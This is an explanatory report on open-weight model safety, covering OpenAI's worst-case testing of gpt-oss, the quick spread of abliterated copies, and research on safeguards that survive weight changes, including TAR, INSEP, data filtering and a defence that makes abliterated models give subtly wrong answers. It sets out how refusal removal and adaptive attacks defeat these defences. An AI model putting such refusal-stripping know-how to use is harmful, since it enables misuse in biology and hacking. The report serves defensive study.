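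In OpenAI's own biology tests, the worst-case model scored one point above o3 on practical knowledge and below it on the rest. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the worst-case model did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. The summary of SecureBio's wider assessment in OpenAI's model card is slightly more reassuring, with gpt-oss remaining below o3 in reliability and depth.

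Removing the refusals made no difference to hacking performance, because the original model never refused the test challenges. The extra training may have helped slightly with professional-level challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error and left the model 3 points behind o3. OpenAI also tested the models on five simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to carry out several steps in sequence, and none of the models succeeded without hints.

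OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the worst-case model did not reach High in either area. On most of the biology tests, the researchers found at least one existing open-weight model that scored about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss. They had not retrained those models or given most of them web access, so the comparison probably understated what an attacker could do with them. Wallace and colleagues wrote that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological risk but would not significantly advance what open models could do. Their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. OpenAI kept the worst-case versions private.

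### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked the computer scientist Daniel Kang, SecureBio and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, to review its methods. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent. For example, it added training data on faulty laboratory procedures and created the test based on unpublished procedures.

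In its *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025), METR says it made 17 of the recommendations and considered six of them urgent. It judged that OpenAI had carried out five of those six and only partly addressed the other, which asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them.

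Outsiders know that gpt-oss did worse than experts on a test of published laboratory procedures, but not what score would have stopped the release. This gap matters because the test, METR inferred, was especially important to whether OpenAI would classify a model as High. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology evaluations. OpenAI also received a recommendation to drop the test from its criteria because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly, but kept it.

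The review's recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account of the review. METR removed a reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request but said this did not change its conclusions.

### How soon people stripped gpt-oss

Huihui AI created a repository for an abliterated gpt-oss-20b on 6 August 2025, the day after the model's release, according to PromptLayer's catalogue page *Huihui-gpt-oss-20b-BF16-abliterated*. The next day, a user called DavidAU created one for a repackaged copy. That copy has been downloaded 52,000 times, compared with 37,000 for Huihui AI's version, according to PromptLayer's *OpenAi-GPT-oss-20b-abliterated-uncensored-NEO-Imatrix-gguf*. Huihui AI also put abliterated versions of both gpt-oss sizes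 on Ollama, where the counter, which presumably measures downloads, stands at 139,400.

Within two weeks of the release, the researcher Jack Morris published a version of gpt-oss-20b that he had modified without abliteration. It no longer reasoned step by step and behaved more like a model before its final training. VentureBeat described its answers as less censored.

OpenAI does not appear to have responded publicly to any of these models. It had little reason to, since it had expected people to remove the refusals and had invited them to adapt the weights.

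### Why a stripped copy could be tolerable

OpenAI made a worst-case version of gpt-oss by removing its refusals and training it in biology and hacking, with far more money and skill than most abliterators have. If that version would have been safe enough to release, an abliterated gpt-oss should be too. By this argument, OpenAI does not need to know who removes the refusals or how many copies they share.

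The argument covers only the harms that OpenAI tested. gpt-oss also refuses requests for hateful content and for advice on lesser crimes, and a model far below High in biology can still help a fraudster write convincing messages. OpenAI accepted that copies stripped of their refusals would do such things, but the worst-case test does not show how much harm would follow.

OpenAI's conclusion also depends on how close its tests came to the true worst case. The released weights remain available, unchanged, as attack methods improve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that better data, more sophisticated tools or further training on the filtered documents could make gpt-oss more dangerous. Its hacking performance seems especially open to improvement, because the model often failed by managing time poorly, using tools clumsily or giving up too early. Better software around the model might correct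 some of these faults without changing the weights.

OpenAI tried several ways to improve the model's performance on the hacking challenges. Letting it choose among several possible next steps, or training it on a stronger model's successful attempts, raised its score by no more than four percentage points. Repeated attempts helped more. OpenAI estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges if it had 367 tries at each. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching public code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

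As attack methods improve, attackers will also have newer open-weight models to use them on. A discovery in 2027 that makes gpt-oss somewhat better at hacking may matter little if a model that is even better at hacking is already free to download. The objection is then less serious for gpt-oss, but only because other developers have released more dangerous models.

Relying on such comparisons can let the accepted level of risk rise. If each new open-weight model scored 4 points higher than the last on a test of dangerous knowledge, every developer could truthfully say that its release added little, but after ten releases the best open model would have gained 40 points. Wallace and colleagues warned about this and advised developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well.

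OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the testing, and OpenAI found them competitive with the worst-case gpt-oss on biology. Releasing gpt-oss therefore seemed to add less risk than it would have a few weeks earlier, although the model was no safer.

A fixed limit would prevent this drift, and OpenAI had one, because it also tested whether the model reached its High threshold. But a company can move a private limit, or interpret it generously when a launch is close. There is no evidence that OpenAI did either with gpt-oss. Publishing the threshold before the tests, as METR recommended, would make it easier to check whether a company had done so.

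### What happens when a stronger model fails

The argument for tolerating copies with their safeguards removed holds only while models pass OpenAI's test. When gpt-oss came out, some of the company's closed models were already too capable to pass. In July 2025 OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks, as having High capability in biology. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach that level. They wrote that safe releases would then probably require new methods, such as ways to prevent people from training a model for certain tasks.

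Models have improved even faster at hacking. In August 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks unaided. Thirteen months later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its closed model Astra had reached "Critical", the level above High. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. An open-weight Astra would fail the gpt-oss test even without extra training.

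Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in *International AI Safety Report*, an update to an international expert review, that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by less than a year. If the gap is still that short, an open-weight model with Astra's hacking ability could appear by September 2027. The update also described safeguards for open-weight models as immature. One approach tries to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, but fine-tuning the model on fewer than 100 examples could reverse this. A developer whose model failed the test with its safeguards removed would therefore have few options except to withhold the weights or accept the danger.

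### Who has adopted the test

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* presented the company's method as a step towards new safety standards for open-weight models. The clearest later example is Thinking Machines, led by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. It released the open-weight models Inkling on 15 July 2026 and Inkling-Small on 30 July, both under Apache 2.0.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) lists the possible removal of guardrails among the things a developer should test. The company ran its own safety evaluations, gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling and fine-tuned the models to estimate their worst-case capabilities. NVIDIA, which offers Inkling on its website, describes tests on "refusal-suppressed variants" (versions altered to refuse less). Testing these variants is close to testing an abliterated copy, though it is unclear whether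 Thinking Machines made them by abliteration.

Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It called comparison with existing models important but not sufficient, and also considered whether harmful abilities would be easier to use because Inkling can handle images and sound or is easy to customise. These questions still concern only what Inkling adds to existing risk, so the worry that risk will rise gradually applies more strongly here than to gpt-oss, which OpenAI also measured against a fixed level. Thinking Machines seems to regard the problem as unsolved, since it offers funding in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* for better ways to estimate both worst-case and added risk.

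It is unclear how widely larger developers have adopted the practice. OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard, a version of gpt-oss for classifying content, later in 2025, but does not seem to have released another general-purpose open-weight model since. A person told the Financial Times that Meta assesses its open models for catastrophic risks before release, but did not say whether Meta removes the refusals first. It is also unclear whether Google, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek tested their 2026 models with the refusals removed.

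### Whether anyone has withheld weights for this reason

In the clearest known cases, developers delayed releasing the weights. OpenAI held gpt-oss back in July 2025 because it could not recall the weights once they were released. Thinking Machines did something similar on a smaller scale a year later, when it previewed Inkling-Small and said it would release the weights after testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). It released them about two weeks later.

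It is harder to say whether any developer has kept a finished model closed mainly because people could remove its safeguards. OpenAI has a safety reason not to publish Astra's weights, but it would probably have kept them private anyway, since it sells access to its best models and kept them closed long before any reached Critical. A decision to withhold weights would be stronger evidence if it came from a company that normally publishes them and had little to gain commercially from keeping them private.

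Thinking Machines proposes to widen access in stages, for example by letting people use a model through a monitored service or fine-tune it on the developer's computers, and to publish the weights only when the evidence supports it. A model too dangerous to publish today might become acceptable once defenders have had time to prepare. But the stages have to be quick to be useful, because a rival could release a similar model before defenders are ready.

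## Research on safeguards that survive changes to the weights

An effective enough tamper-resistant safeguard could let a developer release a model that would be too dangerous without its refusals. Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. They have also tried to make removing them matter less by keeping dangerous knowledge out of models. By late 2026, several defences could resist standard abliteration, but most failed when attackers adapted their methods or retrained the model. An influential early defence also made models much worse at ordinary tasks. Filtering dangerous text out of the training data has held up better, but it does not suit every kind of danger, and developers cannot apply it to a finished model. Most of this research came from universities, non-profits and government institutes, and few open-weight developers seem to have used it.

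### Refusal and knowledge

A model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining. Refusal training later teaches the model to withhold some of that knowledge but leaves it in the weights. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) abliterated Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and raised the share of harmful prompts it answered from 13% to 85%. They concluded that safeguards will remain easy to exploit as long as the harmful knowledge stays in the model.

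Refusals are easy to remove partly because they are so alike. Many begin with the same few words, such as "I cannot provide". *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found that training a small model, OLMo 2 1B, on the first words of refusals shifted its activations along much the same line as the refusal direction. When the openings were more varied, the shifts spread over more directions, and removing a single direction tended to weaken refusal less. The study still concluded that varied refusals are unlikely to be a complete defence.

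Abliteration adds no knowledge, so if a model's training data never covered a step in making a toxin, the abliterated model will probably guess when asked about it. An attacker would have to teach the model the missing material or give it a document that contains the answer.

A safeguard based on refusal works if the altered model still declines, while one based on missing knowledge works if the model answers badly even when it complies. Removing knowledge does not protect against requests that need no special knowledge, such as writing a threatening letter.

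### Extended refusals

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, designed a defence specifically against abliteration. They suspected that short, formulaic refusals leave a concentrated signal that is easy to find and delete. So they trained models to give longer refusals that provide a neutral overview of the topic, decline the request and then explain the ethical reason. When asked how to spoof email addresses for phishing, a model trained this way first explains what email spoofing is. The refusals' openings therefore vary with the topic, which may be partly why the method works.

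The researchers took 4,289 harmful prompts from public collections and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write an extended refusal for each. They added 5,711 harmless instructions with ordinary answers to keep the models useful, then fine-tuned three small models on all 10,000 examples. They then abliterated the original and retrained versions, choosing the edit that removed the most refusals while keeping more than 70% of the replies coherent. Another language model judged the replies to 550 harmful questions.

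| Model | Refusals after abliteration, original | Refusals after abliteration, extended | MMLU, original | MMLU, extended | MMLU, extended and abliterated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | 47.5 | 46.4 | 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 65.6 | 65.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 60.9 | 59.6 | 54.4 |

The defence lowered scores on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, by about one point and made the models slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Abliterating the defended models did more damage, with two of the three losing about 5 points. Abu Shairah and colleagues took this as a sign that refusal had become entangled with the models' other abilities. That explanation fits Qwen2.5 3B less well, since it lost only half a point and still refused nearly 91% of the questions.

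They also measured the distance between harmful and harmless prompts in each model's activations. Abliteration shrank this distance by 38% in the ordinary Qwen2.5 1.5B but by only 13% in the extended version, so the extended version could apparently still tell the two kinds of prompt apart after abliteration. When scored by a second automatic judge, its refusal rate was 89.3% instead of 96.7%, still far above the undefended model's 13.6%.

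These are large effects for such a simple method, but the researchers tested only three small models and one kind of abliteration. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, surveyed the field and found that nobody had tested any earlier defence against more than one abliteration attack. They left extended refusal out of their own comparison, so it is unclear how well it would resist Heretic.

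There is also some doubt about the theory behind extended refusal, which is meant to spread the safety signal over many directions. Young pointed out that even if a model represents refusal in many dimensions, an attacker may not have to remove all of them. In one set of experiments that Young reviewed, distinct refusal directions had nearly the same effect on the model's behaviour.

### Newer defences against abliteration

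Similar defences have done worse against attacks they were not designed for. Kuo and colleagues created ART, which trains a model to stay safe after a simulated abliteration. Brugere and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5 7B, using a harm score that runs from 0 to 1. ART cut the score from 0.80 to 0.16 after standard abliteration, but only from 0.85 to 0.60 after Heretic. Another defence, ReFAT, made no difference against Heretic.

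Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, planted a strong false signal in the model so that abliteration would find and remove this decoy and leave the real refusal mechanism intact. The method takes about two minutes to run on one graphics processor. On Llama 3 8B, the decoy reduced the success rate of standard abliteration from 85% to 1.8% and that of Heretic from 88.7% to 18%.

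An attacker who adapted to the decoy still succeeded on 65% of the prompts. The best of the more resource-intensive defences in the same test did only slightly better, at 58%. Muhamed and colleagues also assumed that the attacker would not fine-tune the model and had no copy of the undefended version. A developer could meet the second condition by adding the decoy before release, but the decoy could not protect a model that is already public.

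Brugere and colleagues' own method, INSEP, has the best results in a broad comparison so far. INSEP trains the model so that its activations for harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the refusal direction, while separate training terms preserve its refusals and its ordinary answers. At each layer it measures

d = (m₁ − m₂)² / (v₁ + v₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the averages for the harmful and harmless prompts along that direction, and v₁ and v₂ are their variances, which measure how widely each group spreads. A large d means that the groups are easy to tell apart. Training pushes d down, so the difference that abliteration relies on carries less information about refusal.

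The researchers compared INSEP with six other defences on eight models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. On Qwen2.5 7B, the harm score after Heretic was 0.17 with INSEP, compared with 0.85 without a defence, and the MMLU score did not fall. INSEP averaged 0.80 on a combined score for safety, quality of answers and retained knowledge, while the next best defence averaged 0.56 and the undefended models averaged 0.47.

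The combined score was a useful addition because a broken model can look safe. One defence brought the harm score of Google's Gemma 2 2B down to 0.007, but only 17% of the model's replies answered the question. A test of harm alone would have ranked that defence above INSEP.

The results still come from INSEP's designers, and the attacks in the comparison used prompts that largely overlapped with INSEP's training data. Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who optimises against the defended model, as the attacker who defeated the decoy did. They also left out fine-tuning, which they treat as a separate threat. Someone can switch to fine-tuning if Heretic fails, so a defence against abliteration alone may mostly stop people who won't try another method. That could still reduce the number of altered copies, since Heretic appeals to people because it requires so little skill.

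### How TAR trains against simulated attacks

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (August 2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues had already taken on fine-tuning, a problem some people then considered intractable. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training. Over hundreds of rounds, it simulates attackers who fine-tune the model to remove that safeguard, checks how the attacked copies behave, and adjusts the original so that the next attack achieves less.

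In symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that make this quantity as small as possible:

λ₁ · E[L₁(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L₂(θ)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over many such attacks. L₁ is a penalty that grows when the attacked copy is unsafe, and L₂ is a penalty that grows when the unattacked model loses its ordinary abilities. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each penalty counts. L₂ is necessary because training on L₁ alone could fill the weights with noise, which would make the attacked copy safe but the model useless.

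L₂ combines the model's error in predicting ordinary text with the squared distance between its internal activations and those of the starting model. The distance term discourages TAR from changing how the model processes harmless material.

The choice of L₁ mattered a great deal. Earlier researchers had tried to make the attacker's training error as large as possible, but Tamirisa and colleagues found that this disrupted only the beginning of an attack, after which the attacker recovered. For dangerous knowledge, they instead rewarded the attacked copy for being uncertain, that is, for spreading its predictions over many possible next words. This eventually held back the simulated attacker throughout its training. For refusals, they used a penalty that favours a refusal over a harmful answer.

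TAR can therefore serve either aim. To test the version that restricts knowledge, the researchers used WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions cover expert knowledge related to weapons but exclude directly hazardous information. The researchers ran up to 26 different fine-tuning attacks, including many that TAR had not trained against, and reported that the safeguards withstood hundreds of training steps, each a small update to the weights. They assumed that no attacker would spend a large share of what it cost to pretrain the model, since such an attacker could train their own.

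### How TAR did in later tests

By 2026 independent researchers had found that TAR gave limited protection and had serious drawbacks. Designers of defences had each chosen their own attacks and measures, so their results were hard to compare. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a standard set of tests, *TamperBench*, to address this. They tried nine attacks on 21 open-weight models and searched for the most effective settings for each combination of attack and model. Eight attacks trained the model further, and the other altered its internal signals while it ran.

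Each attacked model received a score from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Even so, every model, including five with extra defences, reached at least 0.74 under its worst attack.

The published TAR version of Llama 3 8B was among those five. Compared with the undefended model, its worst-case score was 0.12 lower, but its MMLU-Pro accuracy also fell, from 45% to about 18%. Some of the lost accuracy came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves to three models, it lowered the average score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one and had no effect on the other two.

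TAR did better against a much weaker attack that used at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. After the researchers tuned its settings, it reduced the score on one Llama model from 0.39 to 0.22. It might therefore help a company that accidentally weakens a model's refusals while fine-tuning it for its own purposes, but people who want an uncensored model have no reason to stop after 64 steps.

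Hossain and colleagues did not include abliteration among their nine attacks. Kuo and colleagues tested it against TAR, which gave partial protection even though it was not designed to resist abliteration. After abliteration, a TAR version of Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 26% of prompts on the BeaverTails benchmark, compared with 85% for the ordinary version. On AdvBench, the figures were 62% and 97%.

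The figures probably overstate the danger of any single abliterated copy. Kuo and colleagues counted an attack on a prompt as successful if any of 96 variants of the edit worked. When they chose one variant in advance, it succeeded on only 6% of BeaverTails prompts and 30% of AdvBench prompts. Someone who uploads an abliterated model publishes one variant, so these lower figures are closer to what a downloader would get.

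But TAR's protection was not consistent. In a separate comparison in the same paper, abliteration succeeded on 83% of BeaverTails prompts with a TAR version of the same Llama model. The protection may depend heavily on how the developer trains the model, which would make TAR risky to rely on.

The loss of ability was more consistent. Kuo and colleagues found that TAR reduced Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score from 68.0 to 47.4. If a developer released such a model, users could choose a similar one that had lost no ability.

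*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the field and set out 16 unsolved problems. Designers of defences often reported that their models withstood fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other researchers attacked the same kinds of defence, the best lasted only several hundred steps. Defences that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. These results do not refute Tamirisa and colleagues, who had claimed resistance to only hundreds of steps, but a defence that lasts a few hundred steps is a small obstacle to anyone who knows how to fine-tune a model.

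### Filtering the training data

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers led by Kyle O'Brien removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data, so that the model would never learn the material. Unlearning, the alternative of making a finished model forget it, had proved easy to reverse.

Filtering must take little computing to be practical, because a pretraining collection can contain trillions of words or word fragments. O'Brien's team filtered in several stages. Such a system can run a quick check on every document, then a slower, more careful one only on the documents flagged by the first. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

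The filtered models had much less knowledge of biological threats and resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning meant to restore it. Other defences have survived several hundred steps in outside tests. Bengio and colleagues also judged that filtering can prevent misuse of open-weight models more robustly than unlearning can. These favourable assessments are not entirely independent, because O'Brien is an author of the open-problems paper, and Casper and Bengio worked on both reviews.

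Hossain and colleagues tested only refusal-based safeguards in TamperBench, so it provides no outside check, and the comparison with TAR remains indirect. Testing filtering and TAR against the same attacks might narrow the gap. There is still good reason to expect filtering to last longer, because an attacker can undo refusal training by changing how a model uses its knowledge, while restoring missing knowledge requires finding suitable material and training the model on it.

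Casper and colleagues noted that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The main obstacle would then be getting the right data, and it is unclear how hard that is. Someone with a good collection of papers on dangerous pathogens might manage it, while a beginner might not know which papers to collect.

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien's team found that a model that lacked knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. This is a serious weakness because models can now search the web. One unlearning method the team tried stopped the model from using such documents, but it did not survive tampering. Casper and colleagues knew of no safeguard that solved both problems.

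A model that lacks knowledge of a subject might still be worse at helping people research it. Experts find answers online more easily than beginners because they know what to look for and can spot mistakes, and the same could be true of models. Casper and colleagues said that nobody had tested this directly in large models.

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* discarded many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones, which could leave a model less helpful to a student or a vaccine researcher. A more precise filter would need more computing power. Larger models may also need more thorough filtering, since they can learn from fewer examples. A filter built for English may miss the same material in other languages.

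Casper and colleagues concluded that the approach works best when a developer filters out a whole area of science. It has worked less well for narrow scientific topics and for general tendencies such as offensive language or compliance with harmful requests. OpenAI's weak results with gpt-oss suggest that the details of the filter also matter.

Data filtering is especially hard to apply to hacking, because attacking a computer system and defending it require overlapping knowledge. Bengio and colleagues pointed out that customers value strong coding ability, which is also useful for cyberattacks. A developer could filter out enough material to make a model bad at hacking, but the model might then be bad at programming too. Because models have improved so quickly at hacking, data filtering may be least useful against the fastest-growing danger.

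### Making an abliterated model unreliable

In *Fool's Gold* (2026), Russinovich of Microsoft Azure assumed that attackers would succeed in removing refusals and tried to make the answers they got unreliable. Russinovich trained models to refuse dangerous requests as usual when intact, but to give plausible, wrong answers after abliteration. For example, a procedure might look complete but contain a wrong quantity or temperature, so the attacker would not know which answers to trust.

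A small experiment showed that a behaviour can depend on abliteration. Russinovich trained Qwen3-14B to produce a harmless phrase while the training software simulated abliteration. The released model produced the phrase in 0.55% of its replies, and the abliterated one in 99.98%. After ordinary training, the phrase appeared in 78% of replies before abliteration and almost none afterwards.

In the full test, the method met its targets on seven of eight models. After abliteration, 51% to 90% of those seven models' answers to dangerous chemical and biological requests contained a flaw that would ruin the procedure. These rates were 27 to 84 percentage points higher than for abliterated models without the defence.

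Persistent attackers could recover some correct information. By combining 64 answers to the same question, Russinovich reconstructed a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the test prompts with Qwen3-14B and 62.5% with Qwen3.5-27B. Training Qwen3-14B further on another model's answers reduced its share of fatally flawed answers from 83% to 30%. The defence could protect only new releases, because if the original model is already public, an attacker can abliterate that one instead.

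General knowledge scores stayed roughly the same, but the released version of gpt-oss-20b more often gave wrong values for harmless laboratory procedures. In Russinovich's audit, the false details might also have made the procedure more hazardous in 6.9% of the defended models' outputs, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed outputs from undefended models.

The defence could also harm the many people who use abliterated models for legitimate reasons. A security worker or researcher might download a copy without knowing about the defence and act on a confident falsehood, whereas with an ordinary refusal they would know that they were not getting an answer. Russinovich wrote that developers would have to disclose the defence, but a warning on the original model's page might not reach people who download a repackaged copy from someone else.

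### Who did the research

Most of the work came from organisations that do not release major open-weight models:

| Work | Who carried it out |
|---|---|
| TAR | The non-profit Center for AI Safety, Lapis Labs, the company Gray Swan AI and several American universities |
| Extended refusal | King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, Saudi Arabia |
| *Deep Ignorance* | The non-profit EleutherAI and the British government's AI Security Institute |
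| TamperBench | The University of Waterloo, the non-profit FAR.AI and other universities |
| ART and the decoy defence | Mainly Carnegie Mellon University |
| INSEP | The bank JPMorgan Chase |
| *Fool's Gold* | Microsoft |

Public and charitable money supported some of this research. Hossain and colleagues ran TamperBench on the Center for AI Safety's computers, and members of the team had grants from Canadian and German public bodies and from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. Corporate sponsors of the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre, also contributed resources.

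Developers have some reason to leave this research to others. A company that adds a safeguard pays for the extra training and may get a weaker product, while most of the benefit goes to people who would otherwise be victims of misuse. Legal risk could give companies more reason to add safeguards. Tamirisa and colleagues argued that American developers might be liable for foreseeable harm if criminals could easily customise their models.

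Developers may also do more than they publish, but their technical reports contain little sign of it. Casper and colleagues found that the reports for most leading open-weight models described no tests of altered versions. As of March 2026, they knew of only one such model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarially fine-tuning it before release. Thinking Machines published its tests of Inkling four months later.

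Among large technology companies, OpenAI and Microsoft have come closest to investing in safeguards of this kind. OpenAI filtered the data for a model it released. Microsoft publishes the open-weight Phi models, but Russinovich tested *Fool's Gold* on other companies' models and did not report that Microsoft had used it in a release.

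## Whether newer open models resist refusal removal better

Few developers seem to have built defences against abliteration, but newer models might resist it anyway if changes to their design or training interfere with the edit. In November 2026, Young tested this on four model families and found that the newer models were not always more resistant. The newer OLMo model kept many more refusals after ordinary abliteration, but a different method removed most of them. The newer Mistral model was no harder to alter than its predecessor. Google and Qwen do not claim in their documentation that their newer models resist such editing.

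### How Young compared the models

Heretic's creator, Weidmann, had reported that older models were usually easy to abliterate but that the standard approach was often "woefully inadequate" on the latest ones. Weidmann made this claim while arguing for Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA), a newer method that is now Heretic's default. ARA alters the weights so that the model processes harmful prompts more like harmless ones, without looking for a refusal direction. Young knew of no earlier independent test of Weidmann's claim.

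Young compared an older and a newer model from each of four families: Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma, Mistral AI's Mistral Small, and OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. These models had 22 to 32 billion parameters, and the two in each pair were released 9 to 23 months apart. Young also tested a fifth pair of smaller Qwen models.

After altering each model, Young used an automatic classifier called WildGuard to count how many of 972 harmful prompts the model still refused. To measure damage, Young compared the altered model with the original on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and following instructions. Every method had the same limited number of attempts on each model, so a more persistent person might remove more refusals than these results show.

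### What happened in each family

The table gives the share of harmful prompts that the older and newer models refused. The direction-based column averages three methods, or four for the small pair.

| Older and newer model | Before editing | After direction-based methods | After ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B → Qwen3.8 27B | 76.8% → 89.9% | 31.3% → 42.1% | 6.1% → 40.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B → Gemma 4 31B | 88.3% → 89.3% | 61.4% → 66.1% | 26.6% → 0.6% |
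| OLMo 2 32B → Olmo 3.1 32B | 83.2% → 84.1% | 21.5% → 58.3% | 13.3% → 10.8% |
| Mistral Small 2409 → 3.2 | 55.7% → 73.6% | 14.5% → 13.2% | 4.9% → 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B → Qwen3.5 4B | 72.1% → 88.5% | 24.8% → 42.1% | 4.7% → 18.9% |

The OLMo results fit Weidmann's claim best. The two original models refused about equally often, but the newer one kept far more refusals after direction-based editing, while ARA worked about as well on both. The Allen Institute also developed the WildGuard classifier and trained both OLMo models partly on its data, so WildGuard might have classified their responses differently from those of other models. But a second classifier found a similar increase in remaining refusals, 32 percentage points compared with WildGuard's 37.

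Gemma 4 kept more refusals than Gemma 2 after direction-based editing only because of 200 prompts that Young had compiled, all requests for malicious code. On the other 772 prompts, which came from public collections, Gemma 4 kept 6.8 points fewer refusals than Gemma 2. One direction-based method failed completely on Gemma 4, which still refused 90.1% of all the prompts, about as many as before, but after ARA it refused almost none.

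Qwen3.8 refused more prompts than its predecessor after both kinds of editing. But it also refused 13 percentage points more before editing, which is enough to account for its 11-point lead after direction-based editing. Its larger lead after ARA is doubtful because it rests on a single run. Young's ARA version of Qwen3.8 refused 40.4% of the prompts, while a public version someone else made with ARA refused 26.4% of the same prompts.

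Before editing, Mistral Small 3.2 also refused more than its predecessor, by 18 points, but both kinds of editing brought the two models down to about the same level.

Most of the altered models lost little ability. Their average scores on the five tests changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points, though some lost more on a single test. On a programming test, an altered OLMo 2 dropped 13.2 points and an altered Gemma 4 dropped 8.4. Not every answer that got past a refusal did what the user had asked. In the four main families, a separate classifier judged about three quarters of these answers harmful.

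### Why the answer is "not uniformly"

Averaged over the four main families, direction-based methods left refusals 12.8 points higher on the newer models. The families differed so much that the 95% confidence interval runs from a decrease of 13.9 points to an increase of 39.5. Newer models were harder to abliterate in the OLMo family but not in the Mistral Small family.

Chance also affects the results substantially, because these tools search for settings partly at random. When Young repeated all ten edits of the small Qwen models, the refusal rate typically changed by 9.4 points and in one case by 25.2. The 14-point increase after ARA in that pair disappeared. Young edited the larger models only once with each method, so similar swings could explain many of the differences between them. Only OLMo's increase after direction-based editing exceeded the expected variation by both of Young's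 estimates, and that result did not hold under the most cautious assumptions.

Young's comparison of Gemma 2 with Gemma 4 also covers too few releases to establish a trend, and it skips Gemma 3. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) tested four generations of Gemma against automatically evolved jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and found that safety got worse in Gemma 3. That study measured resistance to prompts, but resistance to changes in the weights probably also rises and falls between releases.

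The refusal rates of the models Young altered also overstate how well the newer models resist refusal removal in practice. Young examined eight altered models that other people had published, and four refused less than Young's best version of the same model. A public version of Qwen3.8 refused 1.4% of the prompts, compared with 14.0% for Young's best, and one of Olmo 3.1 refused 0.7%, compared with 10.8%. Their average test scores stayed within a point of the originals'. For someone who downloads one of these copies, the newer models offer almost no extra resistance.

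Claims by people who publish altered models are hard to compare with such figures. Heretic counts refusals by looking for typical phrases early in an answer. Its count agreed with WildGuard's on average, but for a typical altered model it was 7 points higher or lower. The Heretic project reported no refusals in 100 prompts for its ARA version of Qwen3.8, while Young's two attempts with the same default settings left 59 and 63. Nobody checked a sample of the answers by hand, so WildGuard could be wrong too.

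### Three explanations for greater resistance

A newer model might keep more of its refusals after abliteration because its developer deliberately defended it, because a change made for other reasons had that side effect, or because the editing method suited the model poorly.

The last explanation is the easiest to test because, if it is right, another method should succeed. This happened with Gemma 4, where one method achieved nothing and ARA removed nearly every refusal. Mistral's models are another example. In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) applied a single direction-based method to 24 open-weight models and classed Mistral Small 3.1 as resistant because its refusals fell by less than one point. Young's best edit of the next version, 3.2, reduced refusals from 73.6% to 4.0%. The two teams used different prompts, and Mistral may have changed the model's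 safety training between versions, but the gap is so large that the difference in method is the most likely reason.

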